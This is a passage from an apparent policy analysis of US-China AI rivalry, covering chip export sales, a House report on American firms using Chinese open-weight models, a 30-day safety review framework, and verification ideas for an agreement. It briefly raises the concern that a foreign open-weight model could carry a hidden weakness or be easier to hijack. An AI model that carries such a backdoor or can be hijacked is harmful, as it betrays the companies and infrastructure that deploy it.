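The effect seems small so far. Stan reported in September that the licensed chips were not moving, and in November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new restrictions as a test of the two countries' improved relations.

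The sales therefore suggest that the administration is sometimes willing to risk part of America's lead for money or another advantage, though they are poor evidence that it has given the lead away. That willingness weakens its claim that the US can't spare 30 or 90 days for safety.

### Chinese open-weight models in American companies

Chinese developers are also competing for American customers. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, an article on the cybersecurity news site The Record, lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work.

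The chairmen call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't have to send any data to China, but the model could still contain a hidden weakness or be easier to hijack. CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek support the concern about hijacking, though they covered older models from one developer. The chairmen's proposal seems reasonable for a power grid or a weapons contractor, but the case for it is weaker for a company that uses a Chinese model to sort restaurant reviews.

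The report also complicates the race argument, because American companies adopted these models even though American developers had more capable ones. The voluntary framework exempts open-weight models, so its 30-day review can't be the reason American developers offer too few good ones. Removing the review also would not make closed models cheaper or easier to customise.

### What evidence could change minds

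Epoch or another outside group could measure the US lead over China again in August 2027, after a year of reviews under the framework. If the lead has held steady, the claim that a 30-day review helps China catch up will be hard to defend. If the lead has shrunk by much more than a month, supporters of reviews would need to show that something else caused the change, such as chip sales or theft.

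Opponents should take an agreement more seriously if China promptly issues a warning about one of its own models and American experts confirm that the warning was accurate. A small verification trial would be even more persuasive. Each country could let the other check one training run at one data centre, to test whether inspectors can detect a violation of an agreed limit without learning how the model works.

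Supporters of an agreement should become more doubtful if China conceals an incident that others later trace to a Chinese model, if satellite images show a large data centre that China left off an agreed list, or if a Chinese company takes the lead soon after American companies slow down.

Evidence like this may not change the minds of people who disagree about what is at stake. Those who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world permanently will think even a short delay is too risky, while those who expect that nobody will be able to control such a system will see little value in building it first.

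Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could at least announce who will answer the incident channel and what kind of event requires a warning. Doing so would not weaken either country's position in the race.
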